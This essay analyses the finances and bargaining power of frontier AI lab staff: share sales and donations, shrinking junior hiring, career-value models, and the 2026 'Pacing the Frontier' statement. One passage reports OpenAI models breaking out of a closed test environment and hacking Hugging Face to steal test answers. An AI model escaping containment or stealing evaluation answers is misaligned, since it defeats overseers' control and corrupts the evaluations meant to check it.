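A researcher who fears automation has a reason to sell some shares. Someone with $44 million in a single company could lose half of it if a rival pulled ahead, just as demand for their skills disappeared. Spreading the money across several AI companies and chip makers would let them gain from automation without having to guess which lab will win.

According to Fore, Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% once it reported its 2026 earnings. For someone with $44 million in shares they were free to sell, the first 10% came to $4.4 million at the listing price. That is more than the $2.9 million the researcher in the example could expect from all future pay at h = 30%.

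The rest remained exposed to the market. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders faced restrictions of up to 180 days, so many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. On the second day of trading, the price fell by 8.5%, from $97.17 to $88.91. Employees held an average of about 550,000 shares and options each, so the average holding lost around $4.5 million, more than the example's researcher lost when h rose from 10% to 30%. For well-off staff at a listed lab, the share price may be a bigger financial worry than how soon AI will do their job.

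### Giving the shares away

Some lab leaders also worry about large shareholdings. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly expressed concern about AI workers putting money before the mission. The interview question reveals little, since any applicant can guess the right answer. Giving shares away is better evidence of what people care about because it costs them money.

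About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites *TechCrunch* estimates that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add roughly $53 billion. The pledges amount to about 9% of what staff held at that price. The average match of about 2.3 to 1 implies that longer-serving staff made around two-thirds of the pledges by value. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost of the match. These include staff who kept all their shares.

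A pledge to give shares to charity changes a researcher's incentives less than it may seem to. Someone with $10 million in shares who gives half away has $5 million left, and now needs the share price to rise 76% to make up for $3.8 million in lost pay. If they only wanted money for themselves, the pledge would make them less keen on automation. But people who give away $5 million probably care what happens to it. With a three-to-one match, their charities would receive shares worth $20 million, so the pledge could make the donor care more about the share price. This effect weakens once the charities have received the shares and sold them.

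Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, that 80% is worth $112 billion. The company's securities filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. If they fulfill the pledges completely, each will still have about $4 billion.

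## Hiring and the path into the profession

Shares in a lab only help people who already work there. Everyone else needs to know whether the labs are still hiring, and whether they still hire people without experience.

Anthropic is growing fast while it automates its own research. It grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Meta laid off roughly 8,000 people in 2026, but this doesn't show that it wanted fewer AI researchers, because the layoffs were counted across the whole company and Meta was also moving other employees onto AI teams.

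### How a lab can automate and still grow

A company can add staff while its revenue per employee rises, as long as its total revenue rises faster. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. If total revenue had stayed flat, that rise would have meant losing nearly four-fifths of the staff. But revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times the figure a year earlier, so the company could roughly triple its staff and still bring in far more per person. Much of the rise in revenue per employee probably came from better products and more chips, so it doesn't measure how much work AI took over.

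Spending on chips also makes good researchers more valuable. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff in the first half of 2026. A researcher whose judgement makes that computing 0.1% more useful is worth about $9 million to the company every six months. Automation doesn't reduce this value as long as people still choose what to run.

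Anthropic's economists describe human attention as the bottleneck in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). They estimate that by August, agents working with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. A company in this position may want more people to direct and check the agents it already has.

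However, Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A company has reason to hire people to answer waiting agents' questions only if the agents' work is worth doing.

Much of the growth has also been outside research. Epoch AI found that the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these are technical jobs helping customers use AI. Whether openings outside sales fell or rose depends on how the total changed. At Anthropic, they would have fallen by 17% if the total had stayed the same and risen by about two-thirds if it had doubled.

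Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce, according to passages of the study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that business departments naturally expand as a company grows and that coding tools let non-technical employees build software themselves. Applied to the company's total headcount, these percentages imply that technical staff grew from about 570 to nearly 3,000, though many of them aren't researchers. The dates of the percentages and headcounts don't match exactly, but the number of technical staff is very unlikely to have fallen.

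### Fewer places for beginners

Juniors' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Job advertisements for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025. By April, engineering and research teams were giving less priority to hiring at the lower levels.

Although their share fell, the number of junior technical employees rose from about 120 to about 415, using the same rough headcounts. But when the junior share of technical hires drops by two-thirds, the company has to hire three times as many technical people overall to hire the same number of juniors. Beginners' job prospects therefore depend on the company continuing to grow extremely fast.

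AI is probably part of the reason. In an April survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers reported hiring less because of AI. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) adds that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work, and that performance engineers, who make programs run faster, saw an especially large change. One person told the company that the team's idea of who it needed had changed almost overnight.

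Other explanations fit the same figures. A newly rich and famous company can attract experienced people who would have turned it down two years earlier. A company that triples in size needs people who can run teams straight away. Promotions also reduce the number of juniors. And Anthropic sells Claude, so a study showing that Claude saves labour is good advertising for its product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before the stock-market listing.

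Anthropic's leaders describe the change in hiring as deliberate. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company now hires more people with "lots and lots of experience" because the "returns on intuition" have risen, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Claude can now run experiments that used to take a large team.

### Who pays to train a researcher

Beginners in most skilled trades do routine work that covers part of the cost of training them. New researchers might clean data, rerun old experiments and fix broken code. As they do this, they see hundreds of results and slowly learn which ones to distrust.

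Suppose a lab pays a beginner $300,000 for a year and uses $50,000 of a senior colleague's time to teach them. If the beginner's routine work is worth $250,000, the year costs the lab $100,000. If agents can do the same work for $30,000, the beginner's work saves the lab only that much, and the year costs it $320,000. Suppose the trained researcher is then worth $150,000 a year more than their pay. The lab recovers the cost of training in eight months in the first case and in just over two years in the second.

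The lab also has no guarantee that the researcher will stay for those two years, because a rival that did no training can offer them more money. Each lab would therefore prefer to hire people somebody else trained, even though all the labs will be short of experienced researchers if everyone does this. The shortage is delayed because researchers who trained under the old system are still available when a lab stops hiring beginners.

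Data on how long people stay would help here, but the available figure is misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. Rapid hiring alone could produce a figure that low, even if people aren't leaving quickly. If a company triples its staff at a steady percentage rate over a year and nobody leaves, the median employee will have been there for under eight months.

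A lab may also expect that it will never need the researchers it doesn't train. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, a beginner hired in late 2026 might be redundant before the company had recovered the cost of training them. If OpenAI misses the target, it may badly need experienced researchers in the 2030s. A lab that is very confident about automation has little reason to train beginners in case it is wrong, though the rest of the profession might want it to.

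A more hopeful possibility is that beginners don't need the routine work. It may just be what employers had for them to do, and someone might learn more from running fifty experiments with agents than from spending the same months debugging five. The senior Anthropic engineer who missed junior colleagues' questions admitted that those colleagues now learned faster. It will take years to find out whether they develop good judgement or only get answers quickly.

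### Lower pay now for higher pay later

Automating junior work can discourage people from entering a profession, even if employers train exactly the right number of people. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows this with a model of a career in two halves. People must do a junior job before a senior one, but they can instead choose a different trade that needs no experience.

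Once a machine can do junior work, no employer will pay a junior more than the machine costs. Cheap junior work makes seniors more productive, so employers compete for them and bid up their pay. If α is the share of output that goes to seniors and χ is the cost of doing a junior's work by machine, then

junior pay = χ

senior pay = α × ((1 − α) / χ)^((1 − α) / α).

These formulas apply once χ falls below 1 − α, which is what juniors earned before automation. The table sets α to two-thirds, so seniors originally earn twice as much as juniors, and scales junior pay to $100,000. In the last column, a dollar earned in the second half of a career is worth two-thirds of a dollar earned in the first half.

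| Saving from automating junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Sum | Value to someone starting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $233,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 | $211,000 | $301,000 | $231,000 |
| 25% | $75,000 | $231,000 | $306,000 | $229,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $283,000 | $333,000 | $239,000 |

With a saving of 10% or 25%, total pay rises but the career becomes less attractive to newcomers, who have to wait longer for the money. Some people choose the other occupation instead, and a generation later there are fewer seniors. Asriyan and colleagues prove that when the saving is small enough, the economy ends up producing less than before automation. Output rises at first because the existing seniors are still there. They gain the most, since they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay, so any policy that prevented the later decline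 would hurt somebody.

Asriyan and colleagues tested their model on industrial robots in the United States, which took over more junior tasks than senior ones. Industries where robots mainly did junior work lost more jobs, their staff grew older on average, and the pay gap between young and old workers widened. They estimate that robots still raised output overall, but that workers leaving the labour force cancelled out much of the gain.

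A coding agent probably saves a lab far more than 25%, so on this model alone, a career in AI research might have become more attractive to beginners. But this result depends on the assumption that senior work will always need people. If a newcomer sees only an even chance of that, the value of the career in the bottom row falls from $239,000 to $144,000. With the same uncertainty but no automation of junior work, it would have been $167,000. Someone who doubts that senior jobs will last should therefore care a lot about junior pay.

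AI has taken over engineering before judgement, which is the worse order for juniors. They would have gained if AI had taken over senior work first, because their own labour would have become more valuable as the price of senior work fell.

In the model, junior pay also falls until everyone who wants a junior job has one. Anthropic has instead given beginners a smaller share of its jobs. Beginners who are hired may do very well, but the rest get no training.

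### Young workers outside the labs

The wider job market shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

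Critics of the idea that AI is to blame point to the end of cheap borrowing. Technology companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2022, then cut back when interest rates rose, according to a Dataconomy article about the venture-capital firm SignalFire. ChatGPT appeared at almost the same time, in November 2022, so either cause could explain SignalFire's (2025) finding that the share of new graduates getting jobs at seven of the largest technology companies had more than halved since 2022.

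The Stanford economists partly answered this by comparing workers within the same employer. This removes the effect of a company cutting back everywhere because borrowing is expensive, but not the effect of a company having hired too many young programmers in particular.

Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory based their measure of exposure on what people actually use Claude to do, because language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, according to Anthropic. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed jobs, but did find tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25, TechInformed reports. *The Entry Point Is Closing* puts the fall in hiring at 14%. In July 2026 McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, where unemployment was 4.2%, according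 to Fortune (2026).

Hiring can fall for years without unemployment rising. If a firm with 1,000 employees loses 50 a year and replaces only the experienced ones, it lays no one off. The graduates it would have hired may take a worse job or start another degree, and neither counts as unemployment. Most applicants to frontier labs are much older or better qualified than the average 23-year-old programmer, so these studies are better evidence about software jobs generally than about AI research.

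### Mathematicians after a year of AI proofs

Mathematics is a closer comparison, because AI quickly took over a core research task there. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI followed with ten advances in August, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow came in September. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate.

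Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to continue in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems on 6 October, and all answered before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

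The headline figure counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% the same as someone who has decided to quit. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so worried people were probably more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an "informal temperature check".

Respondents also weren't asked why their chance of staying in mathematics had changed, though the survey was about AI. Other shocks can also change researchers' plans. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the American government disrupted research funding in early 2025. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months before. Mathematicians depend on some of the same funders, but the phrase "last couple of months" makes the summer's AI results a more likely cause than the previous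 year's cuts.

The mathematicians' spending is better evidence than their predictions. DeepTech reports that about 17% of them spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and more than half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy it. People rarely spend $2,400 a year on a tool they dislike unless they fear falling behind. One respondent worried about a "class struggle" on the job market between people who can afford the best models and people who can't.

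One of the written answers is an example of how automating simple work removes a first step into the profession. A mathematician's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do easy but tedious calculations. AI could do those calculations now, but by doing them the mathematician got a research project, learned a lot, and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc costing $40,000 a year. A third thought it just as plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI's discoveries.

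Some of this also applies to machine-learning students, who learn on small projects that agents can now do, compete on publications, and may lose the part of the work they like. But their job market is very different. A mathematician who leaves academia often gives up research in the field, whereas a machine-learning student can continue it at a lab. The same fear of automation could therefore push machine-learning students towards frontier labs while pushing mathematicians out of research. Testing an idea in AI also takes expensive chips, while checking a finished proof by computer costs little.

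### What employers now reward

Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to implement an idea, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Autonomy and judgement are hard for a beginner to demonstrate, and AI has made demonstrating them harder.

Suppose one applicant in five is strong, and that without AI, 90% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones can produce an impressive project. Then 53% of the applicants who can produce one are strong. If AI lets 80% of weak applicants produce one too, that share falls to 22%, barely above the 20% an employer would get by picking at random. The employer will rely more on tests it can watch applicants take, and on records and recommendations from people it trusts, which beginners have little of.

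*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that mathematics departments stop treating papers alone as decisive and give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. The same approach would make sense at an AI lab. An interviewer could ask why an applicant abandoned one experiment and repeated another, then ask what they would do next if a result were different. Someone who let an agent make every decision will find these questions hard to answer. A student preparing for such an interview should probably use agents to run many experiments but write down a prediction before each one, since comparing predictions with results is an easy way to practise judgement.

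### Joining a lab or finishing the degree

The best time to leave university depends on how long research jobs will last. Suppose a doctoral student with two years left has an offer of $500,000 a year from a lab. They could instead finish the degree on $40,000 a year and then earn $700,000. With the discount rate of 5% used earlier, and h again standing for the yearly chance that the skill loses its market, the two choices are worth:

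| h | Join now | Finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $12.7 million |
| 10% | $3.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 30% | $1.4 million | $1.1 million |

At h = 30%, the degree would have to nearly double the student's pay to be worth finishing. At h = 10%, finishing is only slightly better than taking the job, and a one-in-ten chance that no lab will be hiring in two years is enough to make taking the job the better choice. If the university allows a leave of absence, the student can take the job and still return to the degree, which is better than either choice in the table.

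The case for leaving a doctorate early is much weaker for a student without a job offer. As labs hire a smaller share of juniors, a student who drops out to look for a job could end up with neither a job nor a degree. Two more years of research could also lead a lab to regard the student as experienced rather than junior. A doctorate may also help its holder get a job that AI takes longer to automate, a benefit the example omits because it counts only what the degree adds to pay in AI research.

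### Taking risks when jobs are scarce

A shortage of jobs can lead students to choose more ambitious projects. For example, a safe project might have a 90% chance of producing a decent paper, while an ambitious one has a 30% chance of producing an outstanding paper and otherwise produces nothing. If a decent paper gives a 50% chance of a job and an outstanding one gives 90%, the safe project leads to a job 45% of the time and the ambitious one 27%. If jobs become scarcer and those chances fall to 10% and 60%, the safe project leads to a job 9% of the time and the ambitious one 18%.

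When junior jobs are scarce, junior researchers who have one have more to fear from annoying a manager or refusing an assignment than senior colleagues do, even though the senior colleagues earn far more. Suppose a junior researcher on $300,000 would need a year to find another job, while a senior one on $1 million would need two months. Losing the job would cost the junior researcher $300,000 in pay and the senior one about $167,000. The junior researcher probably also has less saved and fewer vested shares.

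## The bargaining power of lab staff

A lab loses something when a researcher refuses to cooperate, leaves or is dismissed. This gives researchers bargaining power, the ability to win concessions, and the more the lab would lose, the more they can ask for. Researchers mostly use this power to get better pay, but they could also use it to influence how fast a lab automates research and how carefully it tests the results.

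### What the lab would lose

Let V be what a lab produces in a year with its research staff, and V0 what it would produce without them, using its AI systems, its chips and any replacements it could hire. If the staff left together, the lab would lose V − V0, which is (V − V0)/V as a share of its output.

| | V | V0 | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
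| AI replaces most of what staff do | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| AI raises output with and without staff | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |

If AI raises V0 to 90 and V stays at 100, the staff's threat to leave gives them little bargaining power. If AI raises V to 400 and V0 to 200, the staff account for a smaller share of output than before automation, but the lab would lose two and a half times as much if they left.

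Automation can therefore raise researchers' pay while reducing their control over what the lab does. If they want money, their power depends on the total output the lab would lose without them, so it should be willing to pay up to 200 to keep them, compared with 80 before. If they want the lab to pause its research, their power depends on the share of output it would lose, because a pause sacrifices more output when the lab produces more. A lab that would otherwise lose 80% of a year's output should accept a pause of up to nine and a half months. At 50% the limit falls to six months, and at 10% to about five weeks.

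Staff will get less than these limits if the lab doubts that they would leave. A threat to leave is less convincing from a researcher with $4 million in unvested shares than from one whose shares have all vested.

Automation can also concentrate power in a few people. Suppose a lab would lose 80 units of value if all 100 of its researchers stopped working, or 0.8 per researcher. If AI replaces 90 of them and the lab would lose 200 if the other ten stopped, the loss per researcher is 20, or 25 times as much. Ten people can also agree on a demand more easily than a hundred. But they are easier to buy off, because paying each of them $100 million would cost $1 billion, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth at its listing. And if nine of the ten could do the work of all ten, none of them has much power alone.

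No lab has published an estimate of V0. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, but that people still directed the experiments. Agents that need direction would lose much of their value without people to give it. The labs of late 2026 are therefore probably closer to the table's last row than to the one above it, though V0 may be rising quickly.

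### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

The clearest case of lab staff using their power came in November 2023. On 17 November OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. By 22 November the board had agreed to Altman's return, and all but one of the directors who had fired him left.

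V0 was close to zero at the time, since no AI could have trained OpenAI's next model. Without its staff, the board would have controlled some existing models and a famous name. Microsoft's offer meant that employees would lose little by leaving, while staying under the old board could have cost them a lot, because the firing had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

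The revolt shows that staff who act together can reverse a major decision in less than a week, but it is much weaker evidence that they could force a lab to slow down. In 2023 the staff wanted the same thing as a popular chief executive and the company's biggest investor, and winning protected the value of their shares. Staff demanding a slowdown might have to oppose their managers and investors and see their shares lose value. A board facing mass resignations in 2026 could also ask loyal managers to keep the AI agents running while it hired replacements.

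### How long staff expect their leverage to last

Some lab staff already expect to lose this power. On 16 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, CNN reported that employees felt urgency partly because they feared their leverage would fall as AI got better at training and improving itself. According to *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Slashdot's summary of the report, a researcher who had recently left a top AI company thought self-improving AI might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", because labs could replace many people with models that did the job as well. In the terms used here, the researcher thought V0 might catch up with V. CNN spoke to only a few people, so the report doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

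A more pessimistic argument, from early 2026, was that people who wanted safety built into how labs operate had about twelve months to do it. According to this argument, customers have rewarded the labs that moved fastest, so the market does little to make labs careful, and governments are slow. That leaves the staff, whose threat to leave works only while they are hard to replace. AI can already do part of a junior safety researcher's job, and safety researchers may stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, the labs will list on the stock market and answer to investors who want growth.

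An AI that does 40% of a researcher's job may make the researcher more valuable for the rest, so partial automation doesn't necessarily weaken their bargaining power. Safety research may also be especially hard to automate, because people have to check systems that may be trying to deceive them. If so, safety researchers should stay scarce for longer than most of their colleagues. But scarcity would give them no power over a lab that is willing to release its models without their work.

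Some critics of the argument think safety researchers never had any leverage of their own. On this view, labs fund safety work mainly to please their best capabilities researchers, many of whom care about it. That incentive would last until AI can replace those capabilities researchers, which will probably happen after it can replace safety researchers. Safety staff would also depend on the sympathy of colleagues whose job is to make AI more capable.

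The prediction about stock-market listings has had one early test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its listing, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training its next model. A listed lab can evidently still choose to go slower, at least when its co-founders control most of the votes. The listing also made thousands of employees rich enough to quit, which strengthens their bargaining position, and the argument doesn't account for this. Staff may well lose leverage as AI improves, but the twelve-month timeline was a guess.

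### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about automated AI research. The statement says that AI could make the future much better, but that nothing guarantees it. According to the signers, the top labs think they may soon be able to hand their research over to AI. Nobody can say with confidence how much faster progress would then become, but AI could well gain new abilities more quickly than people learn to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". However, competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

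In the statement, AI staff ask only that the US government back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't name any tools, but one might be a way for the United States and China to check that neither is secretly running a larger training project than it has declared. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the staff don't ask anyone to slow down now.

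A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread alarm about the breach inside and outside the labs. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

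The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out and more than 1,200 a day later. Willison, who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 in early August. Most signatories had therefore signed before the statement became public.

A copy of the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that evening, shows where the signers worked:

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of the total |
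|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The other signers included people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Not all the signers were researchers, since they included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

Even at Anthropic, most staff didn't sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are approximate. The Google figure is especially rough, because the signatures came from across Google and the staff number seems to cover only DeepMind. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, not seen the letter, or been on holiday.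 The blogger also notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate.

Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, or nearly a quarter. They included people at Anthropic and OpenAI, where signing looks safe because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed. Some may still have feared their managers or a future employer. Others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, or signed before they knew who else would. Many people evidently saw some risk in signing publicly, but they did not necessarily fear retaliation at work.

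The executives' support was unusually broad. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to thezvi, the most noticeable absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was by then part of SpaceX.

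By the end of November the idea had spread, but people had not agreed on how to carry it out. A week after the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the statement by calling for slower gains in capabilities. In mid-November Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that there was a "fragile consensus" in favour of pacing in Washington and San Francisco, but that no one knew what it would mean in practice.

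Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks was the most concrete step. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect can be this small if smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

### Whether an endorsed statement shows power

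Staff show bargaining power when an employer gives them something it would otherwise have refused. The statement shows very little of this, even though two companies agreed with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also reports Altman's remark that OpenAI helped to shape the statement's wording. The signers asked the government to act, not their employers. A slowdown that bound every lab would not put any one of them at a disadvantage, so the two companies gave up nothing by agreeing.

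Earlier in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the department, though people disagreed about whether that contract kept the same limits. Staff can win concessions on their own working conditions, as Meta's did when their petition led to pauses in keystroke recording and exemptions from it, but these are much smaller than a change in a lab's strategy.

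The statement may still have made later action easier. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that the others know. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a training run they thought reckless, but only if at least 200 others refused too. If each of them believes only a few dozen colleagues feel the same way, nobody refuses. A public list of the 300 could lead them to refuse, even if nobody's view of the risk changed.

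People signed *Pacing the Frontier* for very different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, The Decoder reports, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking in a crisis. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers don't want a pause. The number who would refuse to do their work is unknown, and probably far below the 1,324 who signed.

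Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, described the statement as "softpedaling". He objected to saying that a better future "is not guaranteed" when experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at from 2% to over 90%. thezvi would also have preferred a stronger statement but defends the vague wording because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how large the danger is and whether it is time to act. A blunter statement would have revealed more about what each signer was prepared to do, but fewer people would have signed it.

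### Acting now or waiting

Staff who want to change a lab's course have to decide when to try. Their threat is strongest while AI can't replace them, but colleagues are more likely to join once the danger is obvious. Invented numbers show the problem:

| | Chance that enough staff join | Chance that the lab then gives in | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Next year | 50% | 40% | 20% |
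| The year after | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Here it is best to wait a year, but no longer. If faster automation cut the chance that the lab would give in next year to 20%, waiting would lower the chance of success to 10%, and acting at once would be better. The right time depends on whether the evidence of danger grows faster than the staff's power shrinks. The lab's managers probably know more about V0 than most employees do, so staff could easily wait too long.

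The employees who spoke to CNN leaned towards acting early. The best argument against this is that if an early attempt failed, the lab might dismiss the organisers and screen new staff for troublemakers, and colleagues who thought the alarm premature might ignore the next one. But if staff wait until the danger is obvious, they may no longer have the power to do anything about it. The danger can also become obvious suddenly. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios.

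Some signers avoid the choice by preparing now and deciding later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Lab staff could prepare in the same way. While they are still hard to replace, they could ask for a contract that lets anyone who resigns after a failed safety test keep their unvested shares. The contract would still bind the lab after the staff had lost their leverage.

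A policy that the lab can rewrite is worth much less. In 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules. Customs are even more fragile. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that if AI did all human work, institutions that protect people might survive for years out of habit, but people would have no leverage to rebuild them once they decayed. Leicht is writing about whole societies. At a lab, managers who now consult their researchers might keep doing so after they no longer need to, but a new chief executive might see no reason to continue.

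### Quitting or staying

An employee who thinks a lab is reckless can also leave. The usual objection is that the lab will hire someone nearly as good who worries less about the danger, and that the worried researcher could do more by staying until many colleagues are ready to demand a pause. Even some people who think AI will probably kill everyone make this argument. Others reply that advancing AI now is wrong, whatever a replacement would do, and that people who say they are waiting for the right moment may never act.

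A rough calculation can compare the effects of resigning and staying. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, progress is proportional to their number, and a replacement takes three months to find. One resignation then delays the lab by about 2.2 hours, or about 1.2 hours under the rule of thumb Kwa uses, in which research also depends on chips. Now suppose that staying gives the researcher a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding a later dispute and winning a six-week halt. The expected delay is then about one hour. If years of friendships and rising share values leave only an even chance that the researcher would still speak up, the expected delay falls to half an hour.

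Neither figure includes what else a person does with their time. A researcher who quits might spend ten years on AI safety elsewhere or persuade others to leave. If the researcher joins a rival instead, quitting may not delay AI at all. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they worried about safety, and it is now one of the labs closest to automating AI research.

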